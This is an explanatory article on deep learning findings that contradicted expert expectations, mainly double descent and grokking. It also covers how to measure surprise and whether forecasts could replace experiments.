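# Deep learning results that surprised expert expectations

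## What counts as a surprising result

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that trains large neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. It underlies current chatbots, image generators and AI agents. The field advances mostly by experiment. Researchers change a network, its data or its training and observe the results. A fair number of these results have gone against what most practitioners expected. For example, networks large enough to memorize their training data did well on new data. Some ideas that looked strong in small trials lost their advantage in larger ones, and some published results failed when other people repeated the experiments.

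How often results surprise experts matters because researchers who could predict outcomes well enough could skip many experiments. The question is more pressing now that AI agents propose and run experiments themselves. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) observe that new ideas have become quick and easy to propose while training remains slow. In one small experiment they describe, an AI model suggested adding a second classifier to a simple text classifier and averaging the two, which lowered the error score from 0.432 to 0.361. Other experiments need much more computing. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) draws on over 2,600 experimental records that represent more than 171,000 hours of work on H100 chips, a common AI processor, or about 65 hours per record on average.

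*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) points out that many promising ideas fail once implemented, so even a rough forecast would help researchers try the better ones first. In *TasteVal*, a benchmark of how well AI models design experiments, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) reason that researchers who can accurately predict a result do not need to run the experiment and can save the computing time for cases still in doubt. But if the forecast is wrong, skipping the experiment means missing the surprising result that would have revealed the error.

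### Basic terms

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, loosely inspired by nerve cells, that pass numbers to one another. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. The weights and some similar numbers are the network's parameters, and large networks have billions of them. Training sets their values. The network produces an answer for an example, a formula called the loss measures how far off the answer is, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. This repeats over many examples.

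A network's performance on new examples is usually what matters. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization*, a textbook chapter, compares two students preparing for an exam. One memorizes the answers to past papers; the other has a poor memory but picks up patterns. The first does better if the old questions come up again but may do badly if they don't. Researchers therefore train a model on one part of their data, the training data, and hold back another part, the test data. Test error measures how often or how badly the trained model errs on the test data. Overfitting means fitting the training data so closely that performance on new data suffers.

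Classical theory ties the risk of overfitting to the complexity of the model, which is often measured roughly by the number of parameters. A more complex model fits its training data better, but the gap between its training error and test error should widen. For example, a curve with enough terms can pass through every point in a noisy dataset and still predict new points poorly. But a perfect fit does not prove that a model will do badly on new data, and Dive into Deep Learning notes that deep networks generally do well in practice.

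A language model is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text, typically by predicting what comes next. The first stage of training, called pretraining, gives the model its broad knowledge and takes the most computing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. Nobody can afford to repeat a run of that size many times, so it is especially useful to predict its outcome. Later stages often use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs the developers want and penalizes it for others. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed way of scoring.

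### Measuring surprise

A result is surprising if informed people gave it, or would have given it, a low probability before anyone knew it. Information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded, supplies a measure. If a forecaster gave probability *p* to what then happened, the surprise is

log₂(1/*p*) bits.

A fair coin landing heads carries one bit of surprise, and each further head in a row adds another. An outcome given a 10% probability carries 3.3 bits, and one given 1% carries 6.6. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, domain experts in a 2022 tournament had given this outcome a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, had given it 2.3%. The result therefore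 carried about 3.5 bits of surprise for the experts and 5.4 for the superforecasters, which is between five and six heads in a row.

The measure works only if someone fixes the possible outcomes beforehand. For an experiment, this means stating a question in advance, e.g., whether the larger of two networks will have the lower test error, and attaching a probability to each answer. Otherwise improbability alone is a poor guide, because any exact value of a network's final loss, to six decimal places, was very improbable, and nobody is astonished by it. Baras and Na'aman, in *What Makes Something Surprising?*, give the example of their own abstract, which has exactly 190 words. No reader expected that number, but no reader finds it surprising. On their account, a fact must also matter to someone before it merits surprise. It also helps to look beyond one person's feelings. Currie (2017), in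 *The Argument from Surprise*, ties scientifically useful surprise to conflict with expectations that concern a wide set of people.

A forecaster who gives an event a low probability and then sees it happen has not necessarily made a mistake. Forecasts are calibrated when the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a calibrated forecaster gives 10% to each of a hundred separate events, about ten will occur, and anything from four to sixteen would be unremarkable. Each event that occurs is a surprise of 3.3 bits, but the average surprise over all hundred events, including the ninety that didn't occur, is about 0.47 bits. If thirty occurred, the average would be 1.1 bits, and one could fairly conclude that the forecasts were off. A single event given a probability of 2.3% isn't enough to show whether a forecaster is calibrated.

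Calibration alone would not let anyone skip experiments, however. Suppose 30% of proposed changes improve a model. A forecaster who says 30% every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose between the changes. Forecasts can replace experiments only where the probabilities are close to 0 or 1 and well calibrated.

Forecasters cannot predict an experiment's score exactly, because training usually involves random choices, such as the starting values of the parameters, and two runs of one experiment can end with different scores. Jaffe and Sherburn reran 24 experiments nine times each to measure how much this randomness limits predictions. They divided each prediction's error by the typical change between successive scores in the same project. On that scale, repeating the previous score gave an average error of 0.608, while a predictor who knew the true average result of every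 experiment would still err by 0.211, about a third as much. A miss of that size can come from chance alone, so it is not evidence about the idea being tested. The smallest achievable error is probably higher than 0.211, since they did not count variation from implementing the same description in different ways.

### Five kinds of surprise

A result can surprise experts by contradicting a theory or by revealing a phenomenon nobody had asked about. Other surprises come when experts misjudge the size or speed of an effect, when an idea they expected to succeed fails, or when a published finding does not hold up. Forecasters would need to do something different to avoid each kind of surprise, and the people surprised are seldom the same.

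Philosophers of science have given most thought to results that contradict theory. *The Value of Surprise in Science* (French and Murphy, 2021) discusses Mary Morgan's distinction between results that merely surprise and results that confound, which existing theory cannot explain. Morgan argued that physical experiments can confound but computer simulations cannot, because a modeler can trace whatever a simulation produces back to its assumptions. Deep learning experiments are like simulations in that they run entirely on a computer, using code the researcher wrote. But their data come from the outside world, and researchers have no general theory from which to derive a large network's test error without training it, so deep learning results can confound.

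The usual example of a surprising result is double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again as a model grows or trains longer. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, concedes that two influential ways of reasoning about test error (VC dimension and Rademacher complexity) do not explain it, but argues that other frameworks, which had existed for decades, do. If that is right, people who knew those frameworks could have predicted the result that surprised others. Baras and Na'aman distinguish what a person expects from what it would be fitting to expect. Someone who passes their friends' bicycles outside the door on their birthday and does not think of a party will be surprised by the party, but should not have been. Wilson's argument implies that much of the field should likewise not have been surprised by double descent.

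No such argument is available when nobody had a relevant expectation. Henri Becquerel discovered spontaneous radioactivity when his photographic plates fogged, though he had not been looking for it. Grokking, in which a network starts to perform well on new data long after it has fitted its training data perfectly, looks like a comparable case. Without a forecast, there is no *p* to put in the formula. One can ask informed people what they would have predicted, but asking gives them the idea. This kind of surprise is also the hardest to remove by better prediction, because a model may correctly forecast an experiment's final score while the discovery lies elsewhere in the data.

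Errors about size or speed are more ordinary. In the olympiad forecasts, for example, both groups tended to expect AI to win gold later than it did, and the superforecasters were further off. AI models also misjudge size when they forecast experiments. In the tests by Bansal and colleagues, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was right 82% of the time about whether an idea would help or hurt. But when an idea improved the score by two standard deviations (a large change relative to the usual spread), the model typically predicted an improvement of about 1.2. If the predictions shrink every effect by the same proportion, they still rank the ideas correctly, but they are less useful for deciding whether an effect is large enough to justify an expensive run.

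Experts can be more surprised than other forecasters when an expected success fails. In the same 2022 tournament, forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, hydrogen produced with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among domain experts. The domain experts were therefore further off than the superforecasters on hydrogen, although they came closer on AI. When a research idea fails, the person most surprised is probably the one who proposed it. If the proposer gave the idea an 80% chance of success, its failure is worth 2.3 bits of surprise to them, compared with 0.3 bits for a colleague who knew that most ideas fail and gave it 20%.

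When someone repeats a published study and the effect shrinks or disappears, readers who took the result as settled are surprised. In *Advancing science by designing for surprise*, Evans, Petroff and King (2026) argue that scientists should seek out surprising findings, but they describe a finding as hype if it rests on a single underpowered study, meaning one with too little data to support it. People who doubted such a finding from the start will not be surprised when it fails, because they were right the first time. Anyone who counts published surprises at face value will therefore overstate how often experiments contradict predictions.

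### Records of what people expected

Scored forecasts are the most direct evidence. A known group assigns a probability to a defined event in advance, and anyone can check the forecast later. However, the organizers choose the questions, and they tend to ask more about benchmarks and milestones than about individual experiments. Tests in which people or AI models predict the outcome of a specified experiment come closer to the practical question. Jaffe and Sherburn distinguish judging an experiment before its outcome is known from judging it afterwards, for example by ranking completed papers. They find that most dedicated tests of research judgment use the second approach. Completed papers are a doubtful substitute, since many failed experiments never become papers.

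Surveys taken before a result record opinion at the right time, but they often record only whether respondents agreed with a statement. Agreement is not a probability, so it can't be converted into bits of surprise. Attempts to repeat published work can be compared clearly with the original claim, but that claim is not a probability either.

For the best-known cases, such as double descent and grokking, the evidence of what experts expected is mostly indirect. It comes from what textbooks and earlier papers implied, and from what researchers said after they knew the result, when hindsight bias (the feeling of having known all along) may have distorted their memory. Authors also have reasons to misstate how surprising a result was. Evans and colleagues describe researchers who notice an unexpected pattern, devise a hypothesis to fit it and then present the result as expected, which hides the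 surprise. They also cite analyses in which the most surprising papers were roughly five times more likely to become major successes, which gives authors an incentive to exaggerate.

Even with good records, the rate of surprising results depends on what one counts as surprising. Times Higher Education reported that Professor Dunbar spent six years analyzing scientists' conversations at top North American universities, and that more than half the experiments in the recordings had produced unexpected results. The rate may seem very high because scientists talk more about results that puzzle them, and "unexpected" may mean only that the result differed from the best guess. If an experiment has four equally likely outcomes, the best guess will be wrong three times out of four, though every outcome carries just two bits of surprise.

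## Double descent and the theory it contradicted

### The U-shaped curve

Suppose a statistician fits the same kind of model to many training sets drawn from one source. The fitted models will disagree with one another, and their average squared error on new data splits into three parts:

test error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is randomness in the labels (the correct answers attached to the examples) that no model could predict. Bias is the gap between the truth and the average prediction of models fitted to different training sets, and it is large when the models are too simple to capture the pattern. Variance measures how widely the models' predictions scatter around their average, and it is large when each model fits chance features of its own training set. As a model gains parameters, bias should fall and variance should rise, so test error should follow a U-shaped curve with the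 best model at the bottom.

Textbooks drew a practical rule from this curve. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, quote a standard textbook's warning that a model with no training error is overfit and "will typically generalize poorly". They describe this view as still widely accepted. Theorems also gave it some support. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain the central one, which concerns capacity, roughly a model's ability to fit arbitrary labels. If capacity is finite, then with enough data the training error is a reliable guide to the test error, whatever the source of the data. The guarantee weakens as capacity grows, and for large neural networks it is too weak to provide any information about the test error.

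### The random-label experiment

Practitioners trained networks with more parameters than examples anyway, and the networks worked. The theory could still hold if training only ever reached a small, simple subset of the functions a network could represent. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained ordinary image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, after replacing every training label with a random one. There was no pattern left to learn, so a network could fit the labels only by memorizing them.

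The networks memorized the random labels. One with about 1.65 million parameters fitted all 50,000 of them, then scored 9.8% on the test images, about what guessing would give. Trained on the true labels with the same settings, it also fitted the training data perfectly but scored 85.75% on the test. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 categories, a larger network fitted 95.2% of the random labels. Zhang and colleagues had thought that training on random labels would fail or slow down substantially, but "to our surprise", they wrote, it took longer only by a small constant factor.

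The result is hard to explain with any theory that considers only the network or the training algorithm. Both were the same in the two CIFAR-10 runs, as was the training error, yet test accuracy was 86% with true labels and 10% with random ones. Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of a model's capacity, is defined by how well the model can fit random labels. These networks fit them almost perfectly, so the measure takes its maximum value and the resulting limit on test error is trivial. Regularization, which covers techniques that discourage complicated fits, does not account for the good result with true labels either. The network reached 86% without it, and two common kinds raised that to 89%.

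### Double descent in linear regression

Belkin and colleagues then asked how test error behaves between the small models of the textbooks and the very large ones that memorize all their training data. They found a pattern they named double descent. Test error follows the U-shaped curve until a model is just large enough to fit every training example, a size they call the interpolation threshold. Beyond that size, test error falls again.

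The same thing happens in linear regression, where one can calculate the curve exactly. Each example has *p* features (numbers that describe it), and its label is a weighted sum of the features plus noise. The model estimates the weights, so it has *p* parameters. With *n* examples and fewer than *n* features, no set of weights fits every label, so the usual method takes the closest fit. When *p* equals *n*, exactly one set of weights fits. With more features than examples, infinitely many sets fit, and a common choice is the minimum-norm solution, the one whose squared weights have the smallest sum. Gradient descent, the basic training algorithm, reaches this solution by itself if all the weights start at zero.

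Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, give the error for independent features when *n* and *p* are both large. Let *g* be the number of parameters per example, *p*/*n*. Let *s*² be the variance of the noise and *r*² the strength of the signal, i.e., the sum of the squared true weights. The excess error, meaning the test error beyond the unavoidable noise, is

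*s*² · *g*/(1 − *g*) when *g* is below 1, and

*r*²(1 − 1/*g*) + *s*²/(*g* − 1) when *g* is above 1.

The *r*² term is the squared bias and the *s*² terms are variance. With *r*² = *s*² = 1, the formula gives these values:

| Parameters per example (*g*) | Squared bias | Variance | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 10 | 10.1 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 1.01 |

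A small case shows why the peak sits at the threshold. Suppose the true label is the sum of two features. One example has features 1 and 1, and another has 1 and 1.1, so their labels should be 2 and 2.1, but noise turns the second label into 2.6. The only weights that fit both examples are −4 and 6, whereas the true weights are 1 and 1. The examples differ by only 0.1 in the second feature, so fitting the 0.6 difference in their labels requires a weight of 6 on that feature. For a new example with features 1 and 0, the model would predict −4 instead of 1.

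Adding an irrelevant third feature, which is 0 in the first example and 1 in the second, allows many sets of weights to fit. The smallest is about 0.98, 1.02 and 0.50. The third weight accounts for most of the noise, so the first two are nearly right. The model will be off by about 0.5 when the third feature of a new example is 1, but it is no longer off by 5.

Larger problems work the same way. Near *g* = 1, the examples almost always barely differ in some direction, and fitting the noise there takes huge weights. The noise averages out when there are many more examples than parameters. With many more parameters than examples, it spreads over many small weights, so variance falls. However, bias grows past the threshold because *n* examples provide information about the true weights in only *n* of the *p* directions, so at *g* = 10 the model misses 90% of the signal.

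Even after the second descent in the table, the model does slightly worse at *g* = 10, with an excess error of 1.01, than one that ignores the data and always predicts zero, which would have an excess error of 1. Hastie and colleagues show that always predicting zero is better everywhere past the threshold whenever the signal is no stronger than the noise. The table shows no first descent because the formula assumes that the model has every relevant feature at every size. Under other assumptions, e.g., when the features are many noisy views of a few underlying quantities, the largest models can have the lowest error. The peak also depends on not penalizing large weights. In the simple setting, a well-chosen penalty gives a lower error than the minimum-norm solution at every value of *g*.

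### Experiments on neural networks

Belkin and colleagues found the peak in several kinds of model, including a simplified network in which training sets only the last layer. When this network was trained on 10,000 handwritten digits, its error peaked at 10,000 features, where it could not classify digits at all. With many more features, it did better than the best small model. The researchers saw similar curves for other images, speech and text, and for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. For ordinary networks with one hidden layer, they got a clean curve partly because they initialized each network below the threshold with the trained weights of a smaller one. When they trained every network from scratch, the results varied more, but the peak was still visible.

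In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues turned to the networks that practitioners used. They trained two families of image classifiers and a family of Transformers, the design behind current language models, for translation, and varied the width within each family. In many runs they also gave 5% to 20% of the training images a wrong label, which made the peak much clearer. Without this label noise, the error on CIFAR-10 leveled off around the threshold, but it still peaked on CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 categories) and on the translation tasks.

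To cover all these cases, Nakkiran and colleagues defined effective model complexity as the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit almost perfectly. They hypothesized that test error can rise when this number is close to the number of training examples. Longer training lets a network fit more examples, so the same pattern should also appear as training proceeds, and it did. The test error of a large network fell, rose and fell again within a single run of up to 4,000 passes through the data. For medium-sized networks, which could barely fit the data by the end, test error followed the usual U-shaped curve and was lowest when training stopped early.

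More training data can also increase a model's error. Some Transformers translated worse after training on 18,000 sentences than on 4,000. Extra examples usually lower the error, but they also move the error peak toward larger models, so a model that was past the peak can end up on it. The regression formula shows the same effect. With 1,000 parameters and *r*² = *s*² = 1, going from 100 examples to 900 raises the excess error from about 1 to about 9. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) examines this case.

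These effects depend on how models are trained. OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a summary of the same work, notes that they appear when models are trained without early stopping or regularization, both of which are common. Nakkiran and colleagues found one setting in which a peak remained even with optimal early stopping. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues more broadly that double descent has little practical relevance.

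### What people said they had expected

The second descent contradicted the expectations of classical statisticians, but not those of deep learning practitioners. According to Nakkiran and colleagues, the statisticians believed that models get worse beyond a certain size, while the practitioners believed that larger models are better. Practitioners were already relying on this, and Belkin and colleagues cite a 2017 tutorial that advised making networks large enough to fit the training data effortlessly. Sterkenburg and colleagues point to earlier evidence in the research literature, from experiments by Neyshabur and others, published by 2015, in which test error kept falling as networks grew beyond the size needed for zero training error.

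Practitioners had not expected the peak, and especially not the harm from extra data, since both camps agreed that more data is always better. In their blog post *Deep Double Descent (cross-posted on OpenAI blog)*, about their paper, Nakkiran and colleagues introduce the finding that extra data can hurt with "Surprisingly (at least to us!)". They add that the experiments rule out some natural conjectures, such as that if a network works, a slightly wider one will work at least as well. On the day the paper came out, AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger wrote in *Understanding “Deep Double Descent”* (2019) that double descent was among the most interesting and surprising recent results in understanding machine learning.

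Some people had evidence of the peak without noticing it. The thesis *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff: Textbooks Need an Update* (2019) reports signs of the peak in several figures, although its experiments were not designed to find it. Belkin and colleagues suggest that the field might have missed the peak because statisticians usually worked with a small, fixed set of features, because regularization flattens it, and because it occupies such a narrow range of model sizes that experiments testing widely spaced sizes can skip it.

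These statements support the claim that many informed people would have considered a peak in modern networks unlikely, but they don't show how unlikely.

### How new it was

Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020) corrected Belkin and colleagues' account of the effect's historical absence in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, noting that Vallet and others had demonstrated it in 1989 using minimum-norm regression on artificial data. In 1990 Opper and others proved, for particular settings, that this method's error falls as soon as one moves away from the peak. In 2000 Duin published curves much like the modern ones, using real data. In related experiments, Skurichina and Duin improved a classifier at the peak by adding random features, much as the irrelevant third feature helped in the example above.

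The early work concerned linear methods and appeared largely in physics journals and at pattern recognition conferences. Loog and colleagues accept that Belkin and colleagues went significantly further by showing the effect in two-layer networks and random forests. They also note that some older results suggest certain training losses produce no peak. A reader of this literature in 2018 could have predicted the regression curve with near certainty. The same reader would have found it harder to predict whether the curve would carry over to deep networks, but could still have made a far better-informed guess than the textbook rule allowed.

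Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, question whether double descent contradicts the U-shaped curve. In the random forest experiment, Belkin and colleagues first enlarged a single tree until it fitted the data, then added more trees. Both steps increase the number of parameters, but averaging over more trees is a different kind of change from growing one tree. Curth and colleagues varied each separately. Error followed a U or an L as tree size increased, and an L as trees were added. Double descent appeared only when they joined the two curves end to end, and they could move or remove the peak by changing the point at which they switched from growing a tree to adding more. They found a similar hidden switch in linear regression, where adding features beyond the threshold improves the dimensions used in the fit without increasing their number.

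Curth and colleagues then replaced the raw parameter count with an effective one, based on how many training labels each prediction averages over. For example, a method that predicts from the 10 nearest of 1,000 examples has 100 effective parameters. When error is plotted against this number, the double descent curve becomes a U. This is good evidence that the raw parameter count was the wrong quantity for the horizontal axis, but they studied only trees, boosting (another method that combines trees) and linear regression, and left deep networks as an open question.

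### Whether older theory already covered it

Wilson does address deep networks, and relies on a theorem that takes account of which function the training finds as well as how many it could have found. Before seeing the data, one assigns each possible function *h* a weight *P*(*h*), with the weights adding up to at most 1. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, every function then satisfies

test error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/*P*(*h*)) + ln(1/*δ*)) / 2*n*]

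where *test error* means the true error rate on the source of the data. If shorter descriptions get more weight, a function that compresses to *C* bits has ln(1/*P*) of roughly 0.69*C*. The size of the network before compression does not enter the formula.

This theorem separates the two runs in the random-label experiment, which Rademacher complexity could not do. If a network fits all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and compresses to 10,000 bits, its test error is at most about 26% with *δ* set to 5%. A network that has memorized random labels must store about 3.3 bits for each image, or 166,000 bits in all. Its limit is 107%, which is useless because error can't exceed 100%. Researchers have used refined versions of this method to obtain useful limits for real networks. Wilson cites one that caps the error of a network with millions of parameters on CIFAR-10 at 16.6%.

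Wilson argues that double descent occurs because larger networks past the threshold end up with solutions that compress better. Many more parameter settings fit the data, and a growing share of these are "flat", meaning that small changes to the parameters barely affect the loss. Flat settings can be written down with less precision. Wilson also reproduces both double descent and the memorization of noise with simple linear models, which supports the view that neither is unique to deep learning.

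Still, the theorem could explain the result but not forecast it on its own, because applying it requires training the network and then measuring its training error and compressed file size. Someone who knew the theorem in 2015 should not have called it impossible for a huge network to do well. To predict that it would do well, they also needed to know that larger networks compress better after training, and Wilson calls the reason for that an open question. The earliest useful limits for neural networks that Wilson cites date from 2017, after the random-label experiment.

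Sterkenburg and colleagues raise a related difficulty with explanations that appeal to simplicity. Whether a model is simple depends on the language used to describe it, and they know of no theorem showing that individually simple models predict better. Wilson's theorem does not fill this gap on its own, because it holds for any weights fixed in advance, including ones that favor complicated functions. The explanation also depends on a fact about the world, that real data suit functions with short descriptions. A reader of Nakkiran and colleagues' blog post found a small example of this problem. The post shows a polynomial that has far more terms than data points yet tracks the true curve closely. When the reader rescaled the terms, which changes which solution counts as smallest, the polynomial overfitted badly.

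Work on these questions continued with *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026) and *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026), which covers the networks behind many image generators.

The capacity theorems were true, but large networks did not meet their conditions. As Sterkenburg and colleagues explain, the theorems therefore implied nothing about how such networks would perform. The mistake was to infer from the lack of a guarantee that large networks would probably fail, which no theorem supported. Anyone who relied on that inference was bound to be surprised. Their surprise is evidence against the inference, but it is little evidence of whether better-informed people could have predicted the outcome.

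Double descent became easier to predict once researchers had a better idea of its cause. Nakkiran and colleagues' hypothesis implies that anything that makes the training data harder to fit, such as more label noise or more examples, should move the peak in test error toward larger models. That happened in every case they observed. But they could not say in advance how wide the range around the threshold would be, and the hypothesis allows error to rise or fall within it, so they still had to run experiments to find out how a network near the threshold would perform.

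## Grokking in small controlled experiments

Nakkiran and colleagues saw test error improve late in a long training run, after it had got worse. Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards at OpenAI found a much longer delay by accident. They wanted to know how many sums a language model had to see before it could add any two numbers. Their models memorized the sums they were shown but failed on new ones. According to MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why*, the pair then left some experiments running for days instead of hours, and came back to find that a model had learned to add.

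In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) studied the effect using arithmetic modulo a prime number, in which numbers wrap around to 0 when they reach the prime. For example, 3 + 5 is 1 modulo 7. Their main example was division modulo 97, which has 9,312 possible problems. They trained a small Transformer, with about 400,000 parameters, on a random half of these and tested it on the rest. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, which gave the network no information about the numbers' order.

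Training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the parameters). Test accuracy stayed close to guessing until about step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to become almost perfect. Most of the group's other runs stopped at 100,000 steps, and if this one had too, it would have looked like a failure to generalize.

Practitioners were used to small late gains in test accuracy, as Power and colleagues note, but not to a rise from chance level to near-perfect accuracy. The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. In a task about permutations, with 25% to 30% of the examples in the training set, each 1% cut in the data made the typical run take 40% to 50% longer to generalize. With much more data, training and test accuracy rose almost together. Waiting did not help on one more complicated formula, where the network only memorized its training examples,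 even when given 95% of the problems.

### How the network adds

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer Transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network memorized the training pairs early and generalized after about 10,000 passes through the data. They found from its weights that it adds by rotating around a circle.

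Modulo 7, the method works like this. Place the numbers 0 to 6 evenly around a circle, 51.4° apart, so that 3 is at 154.3° and 5 is at 257.1°. Adding the two angles gives 411.4°, which is a full turn plus 51.4°, the position of 1. The network represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle and combines them using an identity from school trigonometry:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* · cos *y* − sin *x* · sin *y*

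with a similar one for the sine. It then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the combined position. The score is 1 for an exact match and lower for everything else.

On a single circle, the neighbors of the right answer also score well. The network therefore uses several circles with different spacing and adds up the scores. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, a second circle with the numbers 102.9° apart gives these results:

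| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51.4° spacing | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| 102.9° spacing | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Total | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

The extra circles matter more modulo 113, where the neighbors would score 0.998 on the simplest circle. Nanda and colleagues' network used five circles. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbors about −2. When the researchers removed any one of the five from the network's output, the network did much worse. When they removed everything except the five, its loss fell by 70%.

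*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that the network converts multiplication into addition, although multiplication had seemed to need a messier method. For example, modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, adding the exponents gives their product, 3⁵, which is 5. Power and colleagues had already pointed out that the two tasks are identical apart from the names of the symbols. A reader who combined that remark with the result on addition could have predicted how the network multiplies.

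### Why the general solution comes late

Nanda and colleagues trained with weight decay, a kind of regularization that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. To follow what happened before test accuracy rose, they measured how well the network did with only the five circles and how well it did without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorized the training answers without using the circles. Between 1,400 and 9,400, it gradually built the rotation method while test accuracy barely changed. From 9,400 to 14,000, weight decay removed the memorized answers, which had been interfering with the new method, and test accuracy rose sharply.

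These measurements require knowing the final solution, and Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come. Early oscillations in the training loss may be a cruder warning sign. Irina Rish's team found them in networks that later grokked, according to *Training Neural Networks to Grok* in Communications of the ACM. If they reliably predict grokking, researchers could abandon runs that lack them.

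Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, turned the role of weight decay into a theory they could test. Training with weight decay minimizes

loss + (*α*/2) × (sum of squared weights)

where *α* sets the strength of the decay. Once a network fits its training data, it can still lower the loss by giving its answers more confidently, but this takes larger weights. A solution that reaches the same confidence with smaller weights is more efficient, so training gradually shifts toward it. Memorizing becomes less efficient as the training set grows, because the network has to store each new example. A general rule already covers the new examples and costs no more than before.

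This implies a critical size for the training set. Suppose, for illustration, that memorizing takes one unit per example and the rule takes 1,000 units in total. A network trained on 4,000 examples would end up using the rule, while one trained on 500 would end up memorizing, even if it had already learned the rule.

Varma and colleagues therefore predicted that a network that had grokked would lose its general solution if they continued training it on too few of the same examples. They expected accuracy to drop sharply around the critical size, and they expected the strength of weight decay not to affect the final accuracy, since it doesn't change which solution is more efficient. All three predictions held. Test accuracy fell from perfect to almost zero when the remaining training set was small enough, and the curves for different strengths of weight decay nearly coincided. They named the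 effect ungrokking and found it on other arithmetic tasks too.

The prediction is impressive because it was specific. Anyone familiar with neural networks knew that they often forget old skills when trained on new material. But there was little reason to expect forgetting when the researchers only removed examples, or to expect such a sharp drop. Another prediction was weaker, because the theory implied only that a network near the critical size could settle on a mixture of the two solutions and reach middling accuracy, not that it would. At least 6 of 200 runs did so. The researchers attached no probabilities to any of these predictions.

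### Grokking without weight decay

Weight decay cannot be the whole explanation, because Power and colleagues observed grokking in a million-step run without it. Varma and colleagues accept that this makes their theory incomplete. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, also produced grokking without weight decay, in networks whose weights grew during training.

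One explanation for the delay in grokking is that the network changes how it learns. At first, in what is called lazy training, its weights barely move, and it behaves like a linear model that uses whatever features its random starting weights provide. It can fit the training data this way, but it does badly on new data if those features don't suit the task. Later the network changes the features themselves and finds the general pattern. To learn a quadratic function of *D* inputs, a lazy network needs on the order of *D*² examples, while one that learns features needs only about *D*. With 100 inputs and 1,000 examples, one would therefore expect a network to do badly on new data during lazy training and improve once it learns features.

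Kumar and colleagues controlled the delay with a single number that multiplies the network's output. When this number is large, the network can fit the data with tiny changes to its weights, so its features change slowly and the delay grows. The delay disappears when the number is small, even in the Transformer that Nanda and colleagues had analyzed. Starting with large weights also makes training lazy, which helps explain how Liu, Michaud and Tegmark induced grokking on images, language and molecules in *Omnigrok* (2022). *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) supports the two-stage account with a formal analysis, but *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal role of weight size as still unclear.

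*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) found that the way computers round numbers can prevent grokking. A classifier gives each possible answer a score, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities by taking their exponentials and dividing each by the sum. Once every training answer is right, scaling up all the scores lowers the loss without changing any answer, so training keeps increasing them. When the right answer's score leads by 17, the other exponentials add only about 0.00000004 times the right answer's exponential to the sum. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds this addition away, so the right answer's computed probability is exactly 1 and the loss is zero. The right answer then no longer contributes to the training signal, and learning can stop before test accuracy has improved.

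When Prieto and colleagues replaced the softmax with a function that grows more slowly, networks that had previously only memorized grokked without weight decay. When they instead removed the part of each update that only inflates the scores, the networks generalized without the long delay. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) later corrected the rounding error itself. On one task without weight decay, training with the standard calculation reached 61% test accuracy and then fell to 23%, while training with the corrected calculation reached 85%.

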